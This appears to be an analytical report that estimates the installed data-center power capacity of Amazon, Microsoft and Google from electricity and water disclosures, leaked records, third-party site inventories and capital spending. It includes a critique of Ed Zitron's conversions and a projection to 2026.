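The annual reports cover electricity used months earlier. Google published its 2025 data on June 30, 2026, 6 to 18 months after the electricity was used. If its electricity use kept growing by 38% a year, Google would be drawing about 7.8 GW by the end of 2026, which implies 9.8 to 13 GW of capacity. This estimate can't be checked against Google's data until the middle of 2027.

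### Microsoft's use and its reported capacity

Microsoft publishes electricity use for the whole company, including offices. The total rose from 10.8 TWh in fiscal 2020 to 29.8 TWh in fiscal 2024 and 37.0 TWh in fiscal 2025, according to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The fact sheet's electricity data end in June 2025, the last month of fiscal 2025.

The 37.0 TWh equals an average draw of 4.2 GW over the year. Microsoft's use grew by 24% that year, so by the end of June 2025 it would have been drawing about 4.7 GW. At load factors of 60–80%, that implies 5.9 to 7.8 GW of capacity. Microsoft's statements and leaked plans add up to about 8 GW for the same date, just above this range.

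Leaks and company statements also give Microsoft's capacity, so its load factor can be estimated instead of assumed. Microsoft's average draw over a fiscal year is close to its draw at the end of December, the midpoint of its fiscal year. According to the leaked slide deck, Microsoft had more than 5 GW of capacity at the end of 2023. If it added capacity steadily, it had about 7 GW a year later.

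| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 29.8 TWh | 37.0 TWh |
| Average draw | 3.4 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Capacity halfway through the year | 5 GW | 7 GW |
| Load factor if capacity means facility power | 68% | 60% |
| Load factor if capacity means IT power (PUE of 1.2) | 57% | 50% |

The leaked deck specified IT capacity, so 57% is the better estimate of Microsoft's load factor for fiscal 2024. It is also a maximum, since Microsoft had "more than" 5 GW. The definition of capacity is less clear for fiscal 2025, but these results suggest that Microsoft's load factor is near or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If Google's load factor is similar, 9.4 GW is a better estimate of its capacity at the end of 2025 than 7 GW.

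The check isn't fully independent because, where Microsoft lacks actual data, it estimates electricity use from the site's capacity in megawatts. For those sites, comparing use with capacity partly recovers Microsoft's own assumption about the load factor. The fact sheet doesn't include the share of total use that comes from such estimates.

Microsoft's capacity apparently grew by 40% between the two midpoints, but its electricity use grew by only 24%. New halls may have taken time to fill, or Microsoft may have added less than it planned in early 2024. Rented machines could also explain part of the gap, because Microsoft's energy data cover facilities under its operational control. That probably excludes machines that a neocloud runs for it, which Microsoft may count in its statements about added capacity.

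The electricity data are too old to check whether Microsoft had 12 GW in September 2026, as reported. The next fact sheet should be a better test. If average capacity rose from 7 GW in fiscal 2025 to 10 GW in fiscal 2026, as the company's statements imply, electricity use should rise to about 53 TWh at the same load factor. Another year of 24% growth would bring it to only 46 TWh. A result near 46 TWh would mean that much of the new capacity was idle, that neoclouds were running it, or that Microsoft hadn't built it.

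### How much of Microsoft's electricity goes to leased sites

The fact sheet also lists electricity use at 29 locations where Microsoft owns data centers. Boydton, Virginia, used the most, at 3.1 TWh, an average draw of about 355 MW. Together the locations used 15.9 TWh, or 43% of the company's total. Microsoft left out owned sites that together account for less than 1% of its owned data centers' electricity and water use.

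Most of the other 21.1 TWh must have gone to leased data centers. Google's offices and other facilities used about 1 TWh in 2025. If Microsoft's offices and other facilities used a similar amount, its leased data centers used about 20 TWh, more than the data centers it owns. Counting only the data centers Microsoft built for itself would therefore miss more than half of its data center electricity use.

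The data in this list also go out of date quickly. Microsoft's own data centers in Atlanta used 11,718 MWh in fiscal 2025, an average of 1.3 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft's AI site there, has 636 MW of IT power. If the site runs at a 70% load factor with a PUE of 1.2, it will use about 4.7 TWh a year, more than Boydton used in fiscal 2025.

### What Amazon discloses

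Amazon's main sustainability figures are ratios and percentages. In its summary of goals for 2025, Amazon reports that it matched all the electricity used by its global operations with renewable energy, but doesn't give the number of terawatt-hours. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* reports that its data centers had an average PUE of 1.14 and used 0.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Amazon declined to disclose the exact mix of power sources for its data centers, according to Semafor's *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*.

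TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* compares greenhouse gas emissions, not energy use. Amazon emitted 80.9 million tonnes in 2025, and New Zealand emitted 77.8 million a year earlier. About three-quarters of Amazon's emissions came from its supply chain and only about 5% from purchased electricity, so the comparison doesn't show how much electricity Amazon used.

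Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in 2025, but they are a poor guide to how much electricity it used. Companies can count renewable electricity they buy as having no emissions, so their reported emissions depend heavily on their contracts. In fiscal 2025, Microsoft's electricity use rose 24%, but its emissions by this method rose more than tenfold, partly because it had stopped buying a type of short-term renewable energy certificate.

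Amazon's water use gives a more direct estimate of its electricity use. In June 2026 Amazon disclosed its first public total for data center water withdrawals, about 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion liters) in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). At the published rate of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, that corresponds to about 79 TWh of electricity, or an average draw of 9 GW. Because both published numbers are rounded, the result could be anywhere from 74 to 84 TWh.

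The industry usually defines the water ratio using only the electricity that goes to IT equipment. If Amazon does the same, multiplying that electricity by the PUE of 1.14 gives a total of about 90 TWh for its data centers, or an average draw of 10.3 GW.

The ratios also give a rough growth rate for electricity use. Amazon cut water use by 2% at the data centers it owns and operates, while water use per kilowatt-hour fell from 0.15 to 0.12 liters. If both numbers cover the same sites, electricity use there rose by about 22%. Half a year's growth at that rate would bring Amazon's draw to between 10 and 11.4 GW by the end of 2025. At load factors of 60–80%, that implies 12.5 to 19 GW of capacity.

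Jassy's ratios give a middle case of 15.6 GW for AWS, which is near the center of that range. The lower limit of 7.8 GW looks too small because the estimated draw is higher. The upper limit of 23.4 GW would require a load factor of 43–49%, a little below Microsoft's.

The water total and the water ratio may cover different sites, which weakens this agreement. Quartz describes the total as worldwide, but Amazon may calculate the ratio only for data centers it operates. If 10% of Amazon's electricity went to leased sites that used water at the industry average of 0.84 liters per kilowatt-hour, the ratio for all sites would be 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour, and the same amount of water would correspond to only 49 TWh. The water data support a large total for Amazon's electricity use, but they can't narrow the range much until the company clarifies which sites they cover.

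### World and US totals as a ceiling

Official estimates for all data centers set an upper limit on how much electricity the three companies can use. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Google used 30.8 TWh that year, and Microsoft used about 33 TWh, based on the average of the two fiscal years that overlap 2024. The water estimate implies that Amazon used about 64 TWh. Together, the three would account for 31% of the world's data center electricity use, which is plausible for the largest cloud providers.

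The world total for data center electricity use is too high to rule out even the upper-limit case for AWS, which is about 17.6 GW in mid-2024. At a 70% load factor, AWS would have used 108 TWh that year, or 26% of the total. That is a large share for one company, but it is possible under this limit.

The 2024 edition of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study estimates that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. Microsoft's North American operations used about 15 TWh that year, or 9% of the US total if nearly all of that use was in the United States. The US total limits estimates of AWS's electricity use even less than the world total does, since AWS also has many data centers abroad.

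Both official totals are model estimates rather than meter readings. The researchers start with the number of servers and other machines in use, estimate how much power each type draws, and add cooling and other overhead. Errors in the assumed number of AI chips or in how heavily they are used affect the total, and they matter more in projections. For 2028, the Berkeley study gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh.

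The Berkeley researchers converted that range into 74 to 132 GW by assuming that data centers use 50% of their capacity on average. That assumption is below Epoch AI's range for AI sites but matches the lowest estimate for Microsoft. At 50%, the 5.6 GW that Google was drawing at the end of 2025 would imply about 11 GW of installed capacity.

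## What outside counts of sites show

Outside analysts can estimate the power of each data center they identify and add up the results. Such a count could expose a company that exaggerated its growth, but published totals for the three clouds in the US or North America range from 4 GW to more than 21 GW. One critic who searched for Microsoft's recent additions found only a few hundred megawatts.

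### How analysts build an inventory

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centers, tracks more than 5,000 facilities and describes its method in its *Datacenter Industry Model*. Its analysts first find a project in property records and permit applications, often long before the company announces it. They then follow construction in satellite images, and once the roof is on, they estimate the building's design capacity from its cooling equipment and generators. Utility filings and freedom-of-information requests help them determine when the site gets electricity. Finally, SemiAnalysis compares its totals with shipments of AI chips.

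SynMax, a satellite-analytics company, checks the construction milestones it sees in satellite images against permits, company statements and on-the-ground interviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on public directories of data centers, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

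Cooling equipment is especially informative because a finished shell may hold no working computers. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne was building for the neocloud Nebius. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. The shell went up quickly, but in mid-December crews were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW. Another developer advertised a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress there.

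Leased sites are the hardest to trace because permits may identify the landlord but not the tenant. An analyst can therefore measure a building correctly and still assign it to the wrong company.

### The published totals

The highest total comes from the investment bank Jefferies, which ranked 15 operators in North America using data from Aterio. Aterio updates its dataset of US data centers daily and tracks land purchases, approvals and construction, according to its *Google and Blackstone TPU JV, Microsoft Expansion, and Amazon Land Deal* (2026). In June 2026 Axios reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for more than 21 GW in the ranking, over half the capacity of all 15. Amazon clearly leads the three, so it must have more than a third of their total, or at least 7 GW.

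ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S* (2026) gives much lower figures for active IT capacity in the United States in 2025: 2.3 GW at 105 AWS data centers, 1.2 GW at 55 for Microsoft and 0.5 GW at 22 for Google, or 4.0 GW in total. The firm's total for all 2,396 US data centers is 17.2 GW, less than Jefferies attributes to the three clouds alone.

Synergy Research Group publishes site counts and market shares, but its press releases don't give the total in gigawatts. Its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* counts 1,297 large data centers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, run by 21 cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 58% of the capacity. According to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*, their share was 57% by early 2026 and worldwide capacity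 had grown 36% in a year, so the three were growing almost as fast as the whole group.

Synergy also finds that 55% of hyperscale capacity is in the United States. If the three clouds had the same share of their capacity in North America, Jefferies' 21 GW there would imply about 38 GW worldwide. That is probably too high, because Synergy's group includes Chinese companies that build mostly in China. If the share were 70%, the total would be 30 GW.

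SemiAnalysis sells its company totals and publishes only some industry figures. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the world's cumulative data-center capacity through 2024 at about 50 GW. The middle case for AWS from Jassy's ratios, 11.7 GW at the end of 2024, would be nearly a quarter of that.

Much larger numbers in industry reports often describe future capacity. According to Data Center Frontier's *Reports*, by August 2026 Synergy had identified almost 1,500 large data centers that companies were planning, building or equipping. Those in the United States alone would have about 45 GW of IT capacity.

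### The leaked list of Amazon's sites

In November 2025, journalists obtained an internal count of Amazon's sites. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025) reports that Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023, when outside estimates ranged from 100 to 475. The leaked records listed 50 sites in Germany, where one online directory listed four.

Most of the 924 sites are small. As of early 2024, they included more than 440 rented colocation sites and more than 220 "edge" sites that connect customers to Amazon's network, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted as TTNews' *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*. Amazon's space in a colocation site ranges from a few racks to most or all of a very large building. Subtracting both groups leaves at most about 260 data centers that Amazon owned or held on long leases.

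Amazon's colocation sites used 7.8 TWh in 2023, an average draw of about 2 MW each. An analyst who missed all of them would miss almost half of Amazon's sites but only about a fifth of its computing power.

These figures also allow a new estimate of Amazon's electricity use. If a fifth of its computing power used 7.8 TWh, all of it would use about 39 TWh, an average draw of 4.5 GW. The total would be lower if rented sites need more cooling power than Amazon's own. With an assumed PUE of 1.5 for rented sites and 1.15 for its own, the total is 32 TWh.

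An average draw of 4.5 GW is hard to reconcile with the lower limit from Jassy's ratios, which gives AWS 3.9 GW of capacity throughout 2023. In the middle case, AWS had about 8.6 GW in mid-2023, which implies a load factor of 52%, close to Microsoft's. The upper limit implies a load factor of 33%.

The leak also suggests that the estimate of 79 TWh for 2025, based on Amazon's water use, is too high. Electricity use would have had to grow 42% a year from 39 TWh to reach that figure. At the 22% annual growth implied by Amazon's water ratios, it would have reached 58 TWh, an average draw of 6.6 GW.

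### Why two inventories differ fivefold

Several differences in definition separate ABI Research's 4.0 GW from Jefferies' 21 GW, and the table below applies a rough factor for each. The table assumes that Jefferies counts facility power. It also assumes that ABI Research assigns leased buildings to their landlords, because ABI Research ranks landlords such as QTS, Digital Realty and CyrusOne separately.

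| Adjustment | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active IT capacity in the US, 2025 | – | 4.0 GW | ABI Research |
| IT power to facility power | 1.2 | 4.8 GW | Epoch AI's peak PUE for large clouds |
| One year's growth | 1.36 | 6.5 GW | Synergy's worldwide growth rate |
| Leased space | 2 | 13 GW | Assumes that the three lease half their capacity |
| Unexplained | 1.6 | 21 GW | Jefferies' total |

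The assumption about leases fits the available evidence. Microsoft's own data centers used 43% of its electricity in fiscal 2025, and AWS leases about as much floor space as the 24 million square feet it owns, according to TTNews. The growth factor is on the high side, since the two inventories may be only about six months apart. Canada and Mexico could explain a little of the remainder.

The definition of "active" could explain more of the difference. ABI Research's *Hyperscaler Data Center Capacity to Surge More Than 6x by 2035* separates active capacity from available and "under-the-roof" capacity. If active capacity excludes powered halls that still have room for machines, it will be well below installed capacity at companies that are expanding quickly.

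Even so, the figure for Google is too low to be a company total. Google's data centers drew 4.8 GW on average in 2025. If 55% of that was in the United States, its US computing hardware alone used about 2.4 GW, almost five times the 0.5 GW in the inventory. Idle capacity can't explain the gap, because 2.4 GW is an estimate of power used. The entry is for "Google Cloud", so it may leave out halls that serve Search and YouTube, or the inventory may omit some of Google's campuses.

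The AWS entry has a similar problem. ABI Research writes that AWS added 3.8 GW in 2025, but it counts only 2.3 GW in total for AWS in the United States. Some of the additions were abroad, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The averages are also suspiciously uniform, at 22 to 23 MW per data center for all three companies, which may mean that the firm assigns a typical size to buildings it can't measure.

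Jefferies' total is the better guide to installed capacity, though it might still be too high if it includes unfinished buildings or all the power utilities have promised to a site. Counting promised power can produce very large totals. Testa (2026), in *Discussing data centers' grid impacts with Amazon Web Services*, puts the grid power supplied to US data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines. Drawing that much power all year would use 564 TWh, well above the International Energy Agency's estimate for all the world's data centers in 2024, so the figure must describe peak demand or available supply rather than average use.

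### What a count of buildings cannot tell

A company's data center count is a poor guide to its gigawatts. In late 2023 Adam Selipsky, the head of AWS, said AWS had three times as many data centers as its nearest competitor. Microsoft was then advertising 300 buildings, so his claim implies about 900 for Amazon, close to the leaked 924. But Amazon could reach that number only by counting hundreds of rented rooms and network sites.

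New AI buildings extend the range upward. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate that each of Microsoft's *Fairwater* AI data centers has a GPU building of about 300 MW and a 48 MW building for ordinary processors and storage. One such GPU building has about as much power capacity as 150 average Amazon colocation sites. A building count also doesn't show how full the halls are, or how much capacity a company has added by refitting old ones.

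### Zitron's search for Microsoft's gigawatts

In May 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron argued in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that Microsoft could not have built what it claimed. Nadella had said that Microsoft added nearly 1 GW in the last quarter of 2025 and "another gigawatt" in the first quarter of 2026. (The second statement replaces an assumption behind the running total of 12 GW for Microsoft.) Zitron estimated that Microsoft had claimed about 4 GW of additions over two years, and he tried to locate the buildings.

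Zitron searched for projects that Microsoft had announced or begun in recent years and found almost none in operation. At three sites in Catawba County, North Carolina, where Microsoft broke ground in 2024, work was at an early stage or had resumed after a delay. Sites in Quebec City and San Antonio were still under construction. Microsoft had not yet broken ground on land it bought in 2024 in Granger, Indiana, and it did not expect to finish two Des Moines projects from 2021 until 2028.

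The exceptions were the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, which Zitron credited with 117 MW and 225 MW. Zitron estimated that most of the other projects were 200 to 300 MW each, so Microsoft would have needed to finish at least 13 of them unnoticed to add 4 GW. Zitron concluded that Microsoft had added no more than 500 MW in the past year and was probably counting capacity under contract. Zitron also doubted that the whole industry had opened more than 3 GW in two years.

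The electricity data contradict the strongest versions of this argument. Microsoft used 7.2 TWh more in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, which raised its average draw by 0.8 GW. That is more than twice the capacity Zitron found at the Fairwater sites, neither of which was operating by the end of fiscal 2025. Fuller use of older halls may explain some of the increase. Google's average draw rose by about 2 GW between 2023 and 2025, which would need about 3.4 GW of capacity at a 60% load factor. By that estimate, Google alone added more capacity than Zitron thought the whole industry had.

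Other inventories also found much more construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW that came online in 2025. The Tribune's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending* reports that Jefferies counted 8.9 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects and misses many others. They say two cloud companies alone had more capacity under construction than Sightline's 5 GW for the United States in 2026.

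These totals are still hard to reconcile with what the companies reported. Amazon says it added 3.9 GW in 2025, and Microsoft's statements imply it added about 3 GW. Together that is more than Sightline's total for the industry and over three-quarters of Jefferies'. Construction abroad could explain the difference if the inventories cover only North America, and the companies may also count rented machines or refitted halls. It is therefore reasonable for Zitron to ask where the gigawatts are, though a figure of a few hundred megawatts is wrong.

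### Where the missing capacity could be

Much of it is probably in buildings that Microsoft leases. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that in the third quarter of 2023 Microsoft leased nearly as much data-center capacity as the North American market had in 2022. Companies often sign such leases before construction starts, and a building that takes two years to build would open in 2025 or later. Since the landlord usually handles the land and permits, a search for Microsoft's own projects will miss many of these buildings.

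Zitron concedes that landlords and neoclouds could supply some of the capacity, but doubts that they could supply several gigawatts without any evidence linking it to Microsoft. Such evidence can be hard to find, though. The landlord QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution had to request public records to find the site, according to Where's Your Ed At.

Microsoft also expands campuses that it announced years ago. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft had about 130,000 GPUs in four Arizona buildings by late 2025, two of which opened that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* lists 81 MW at Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, in January 2025, citing county air-quality records. Zitron mentions Goodyear as a likely location for new chips, but Microsoft began building there in 2018, so a search for recently announced sites would miss it.

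In July 2026 Microsoft said it had opened 88 data centers in fiscal 2026. If it added about 4 GW that year, they averaged roughly 45 MW each. A data center of that size, added to an old campus or rented abroad, would attract much less attention than the 200 to 300 MW projects on Zitron's list. This helps explain the claimed gigawatts but doesn't confirm them, because the count of 88 is Microsoft's own.

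### Two faulty conversions

To test Microsoft's claim, Zitron also estimated how many chips the 4 GW could power. At a PUE of 1.35, 2.96 GW is left for IT equipment, which Zitron equates to 284,600 H100s. That is 10.4 kilowatts per chip, but an H100 uses at most about 0.7 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, so Zitron seems to have counted servers instead of chips. Multiplying by eight gives about 2.3 million chips.

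The correction alone doesn't support Microsoft's capacity claim. Zitron cites a report that Microsoft bought 450,000 H100s in 2024, which would use only a fifth of the 2.96 GW. But AI chips account for only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW, so chip purchases can't show whether the rest exists.

A second calculation uses depreciation, the charge a company records as its equipment ages. Zitron assumes each chip costs $50,000, spread over 24 quarters. A $400 million rise in quarterly depreciation then corresponds to 192,000 chips, which draw about 230 MW. But $400 million was Google's increase. Microsoft's quarterly depreciation rose by $969 million, which by the same method corresponds to 465,000 chips and 560 MW.

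That figure covers only the chips. Multiplying it by Epoch AI's factors of 1.53 for the rest of the servers and 1.14 for the network equipment gives about 970 MW of IT power. This is very close to the gigawatt Microsoft reported, though partly by luck, because depreciation also covers buildings and ordinary servers. With the right input, the method gives no reason to doubt Microsoft's statement.

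### The power of Fairwater Atlanta

Zitron's estimate for Fairwater Atlanta is based on air permits for backup generators of about 2.5 MW each. Three buildings have a total of 90 generators, or 225 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* uses satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. The table compares the two methods for each building.

| Buildings | Backup generators in the permits | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power | Operational from, according to Epoch AI |
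|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 150 MW | 321 MW | October 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | 163 MW | 315 MW | June 2026 |
| All four | 313 MW | 636 MW | June 2026 |

Zitron generously assumed that three buildings were complete in May 2026, when Epoch AI considered only two operational. The fair comparison for that month is therefore Zitron's 225 MW against Epoch AI's 321 MW. The actual gap is wider, because Zitron's figure covers power for the whole facility, while Epoch AI's excludes cooling. Epoch AI's figure doubled to 636 MW in June, after Zitron's article was published.

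Generator capacity is a poor measure of this site's power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the Atlanta GPUs have no on-site backup generation because the local grid is reliable enough. The generators presumably support other equipment, and their capacity is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for both pairs of buildings. SemiAnalysis' estimate of about 350 MW for a standard Fairwater pair is also much closer to Epoch AI's figure than to the generators' capacity, although both groups rely on satellite images and could share some errors.

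Zitron was partly right about Fairwater Wisconsin. Nadella had described the site as "going live" ahead of schedule, but Microsoft told the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel that it wasn't online yet. But the 117 MW estimate is probably too low. It comes from a 2023 permit for one building, and Ontiveros and colleagues put the GPU building there at about 300 MW.

### What the companies still don't disclose

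Zitron's complaint about disclosure is valid. On May 4, 2026, Zitron asked Microsoft whether the capacity it had "added" was active and earning revenue, and where that capacity was besides the two Fairwater sites. A representative promised to reply that day but never did. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had also declined to say how much electricity the Atlanta site would use. Microsoft's competitors can be just as unclear. Amazon called its Indiana AI campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running.

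Companies could disclose more without revealing where every data center is. CoreWeave publishes separate figures for the power it has under contract and the power in active use. According to Where's Your Ed At, it had 3.1 GW under contract but added only 260 MW of active power in the last quarter of 2025. If Microsoft published the same two figures, investors could see whether its latest gigawatt was in use or only under contract.

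## A combined estimate for the three clouds

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 35 GW of installed data-center capacity, with a plausible range of 26 to 46 GW. These totals are in facility power and include leased buildings. The table gives each company's share in gigawatts.

| Company | Low | Middle | High | Source of the middle figure | What the source measures |
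|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 10.4 | 15.6 | 22.6 | Jassy's statements, October 2025 to 2026 | Power capacity, type not stated |
| Microsoft | 7.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | Leaked deck of early 2024 plus reported additions to December 2025 | IT power in the deck, not stated afterwards |
| Google | 8.0 | 9.4 | 11.2 | Electricity use in 2025, published June 2026 | Average use, converted at a 60% load factor |
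| **Total** | **26** | **35** | **46** | | |

In the middle column, a gigawatt means facility power wherever the company doesn't specify. The low column is each company's estimated power draw at the end of 2025 divided by a load factor of 70%. Those draws are 5.6 GW for Google, 5.2 GW for Microsoft if its use kept growing by 24% a year, and 7.3 GW for Amazon if its use grew by 22% a year from the level in the leaked 2023 records. The high column uses a 50% load factor for Google and Amazon, with Amazon's draw estimated from its water use instead of the leaked records. For Microsoft, it counts every reported gigawatt as IT power and adds 20% for cooling and other overhead.

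The three companies are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If the errors in their estimates were independent, the total would probably be between 29 and 43 GW. But a wrong load factor would affect more than one company's estimate, so the range should be somewhat wider.

Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a slightly lower number for Microsoft. According to Rallies' *Morgan Stanley Projects Microsoft AI Capacity to Hit 20GW by Fiscal 2028*, the bank expects growth from roughly 5 GW in fiscal 2024 to nearly 20 GW in fiscal 2028. At a constant growth rate, Microsoft would have had 8.4 GW at the end of 2025. Rallies calls this AI capacity, but the starting point matches the leaked total for the whole company.

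### Narrowing the range for Amazon

Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* resolves two doubts about the water-based estimate. It bases the water ratio on IT load alone, and its total of 9.4 billion liters covers leased, owned and shared data centers together. These figures imply that the facilities used 89 TWh in 2025, an average draw of 10.2 GW. Amazon calls the ratio global but doesn't confirm that it covers all the leased and shared sites, so the estimate could be too high.

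Thompson, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), analysts at the bank Barclays, did the same calculation in *Powering AI*. They arrived at about 91 TWh, which they converted into about 13 GW of IT capacity by assuming 70% utilization. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 13 GW of IT power needs 15.6 GW of facility power, the same as the middle figure for AWS.

The leaked 2023 records still suggest a lower figure. With 15.6 GW of capacity, AWS would have a load factor of 72% according to the water data and 47% according to the leak. Both are possible, which is a reason to keep the middle figure between them.

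Two other estimates are close to it. *Is Amazon Underestimated?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that Justin Post, an analyst at BofA Securities, put AWS at about 15 GW in the third quarter of 2025. AWS added more than 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter, which would bring it to just over 16 GW. Post worked from Amazon's commentary and past spending, so his estimate isn't independent of Jassy's ratios.

A count of buildings provides a more independent estimate. *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026), by Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects, lists 13.9 GW in operation in September 2026. The accompanying data cover 825 US buildings, some unfinished, so the 13.9 GW is presumably a US total. If 70% of AWS's capacity is in the United States, it had about 20 GW worldwide. Subtracting the nearly 5 GW it probably added between January and September leaves about 15 GW at the end of 2025.

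### The assumptions that matter most

The total depends most on how much capacity AWS added in 2023 and 2024. If AWS doubled its capacity, as Jassy said, each extra gigawatt added in those two years raises the 2025 total by 2 GW. The total for the three clouds would be 39 GW if AWS added 2 GW more than the middle case assumes, and 31 GW if it added 2 GW less.

The next largest uncertainty is how the companies define a gigawatt. If Amazon and Microsoft both report IT power, the total rises by about 5 GW, to 40 GW. Lowering Google's assumed load factor from 70% to 50% adds only about 3 GW.

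Reading "built" strictly, as only the data centers the companies own, would lower the total much more than any of these. *AWS reports record expansion in 2025* (Oladimeji, 2026) confirms that AWS owns only about half of its data-center footprint, and Microsoft's own sites account for 43% of its electricity. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft took more than 60% of all turnkey capacity (finished space ready for a tenant's servers) leased between early 2023 and mid-2024. If the two companies' ownership shares also apply to power, they own about 12 of their 25.6 GW. Even if Google owned every building it uses, the three would own no more than about 22 GW.

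### From 2006 to 2026

Only Google's electricity data goes back far enough to cover the early years. In the middle estimates, Google had about 27% of the three clouds' capacity in both 2022 and 2025. The first three rows below are calculated from Google's electricity use, assuming the same share in earlier years and a load factor of 60%.

| Date | Capacity of the three clouds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
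| Mid-2010 | under 2 GW | Google's use, scaled up |
| Mid-2014 | 3 GW | Google's use, scaled up |
| Mid-2020 | 10 GW | Google's use, scaled up |
| End of 2022 | 16 GW | Sum of company estimates |
| End of 2023 | 19 GW | Sum of company estimates |
| End of 2024 | 25 GW | Sum of company estimates |
| End of 2025 | 35 GW | Sum of company estimates |
| End of 2026 | 49 GW | Projection |

The figures for 2010 and 2014 are probably too high. Google was already running a huge search engine when AWS and Azure were young, so it likely had more than 27% of the total.

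The three companies took about 16 years to reach 16 GW, then added 19 GW in the next three years. About 54% of their capacity at the end of 2025 was therefore less than three years old. That share was half for AWS, according to Jassy, 54% for Google, based on its electricity use, and 60% for Microsoft, if it added 1 GW in 2023.

Growth also sped up within those three years, from about 21% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. The 2025 rate is close to the 36% that Synergy Research Group found for large data centers worldwide in the year to early 2026. Before the AI boom, the world's data-center capacity grew 12–15% a year, according to *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024).

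The projection for 2026 adds 6.7 GW for AWS, based on its spending, and 4 GW for Microsoft, based on its recent pace of about 1 GW a quarter. It also assumes that Google's electricity use keeps growing by 38% a year. If the projection is right, the three companies will add nearly as much capacity in 2026 as they had built by 2022, and about two-thirds of their capacity will be under four years old.

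### Whether the companies spent enough

We can use capital spending to check whether the companies could have afforded these additions. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together planned to spend $495 billion that year. This was 61% more than in 2025 and six times the 2020 level, which implies about $307 billion in 2025 and $82 billion in 2020. If spending also grew by 61% in both 2024 and 2025, it was about $191 billion in 2024 and $118 billion in 2023.

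The plans for 2026 have since grown. Amazon raised its budget from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory prices (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives $190 billion for Microsoft, and GeekWire reported early in the year that Alphabet expected to spend $175–185 billion. With the midpoint of Alphabet's range, the total is about $590 billion. That may be low, since Alphabet spent more than $51 billion in one quarter.

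An AI data center, including its chips, costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates $35.8 billion for 946 MW at SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, and Epoch AI estimates $24.1 billion for 636 MW at Fairwater Atlanta. The cost per gigawatt is nearly identical at both sites and at every stage of construction in Memphis, so Epoch AI evidently applies a standard cost per watt, and the two estimates aren't independent evidence. At a PUE of 1.2, the cost is about $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

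Other estimates are similar. S&P Global estimates $25–30 billion per gigawatt for a data center that runs trained AI models. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a 1 GW AI campus at about $41 billion, with one-third going to real estate and power infrastructure and two-thirds to IT equipment.

Ordinary cloud halls are cheaper, mainly because the computers inside them cost less. *AI Data Centers* (Amara, 2026), an article on a website about AI tools, reports that the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend put the average building cost at $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, up from $6–8 million before 2022. That is $10.7 billion per gigawatt without computers. Patel and colleagues put an ordinary server at about 1 kilowatt, so a gigawatt of facility power could run about 830,000 of them. At an assumed $12,000 each, the servers would add $10 billion, bringing the total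 to about $21 billion.

The table shows how many gigawatts each year's spending could have bought at these two prices, next to the additions in the middle estimate.

| Year | Capital spending | If all of it bought AI sites | If all of it bought ordinary halls | Estimated additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $118 billion | 3.7 GW | 5.6 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 2024 | $191 billion | 6.0 GW | 9.1 GW | 6.0 GW |
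| 2025 | $307 billion | 9.6 GW | 14.6 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2026 | $590 billion | 18 GW | 28 GW | 14 GW |

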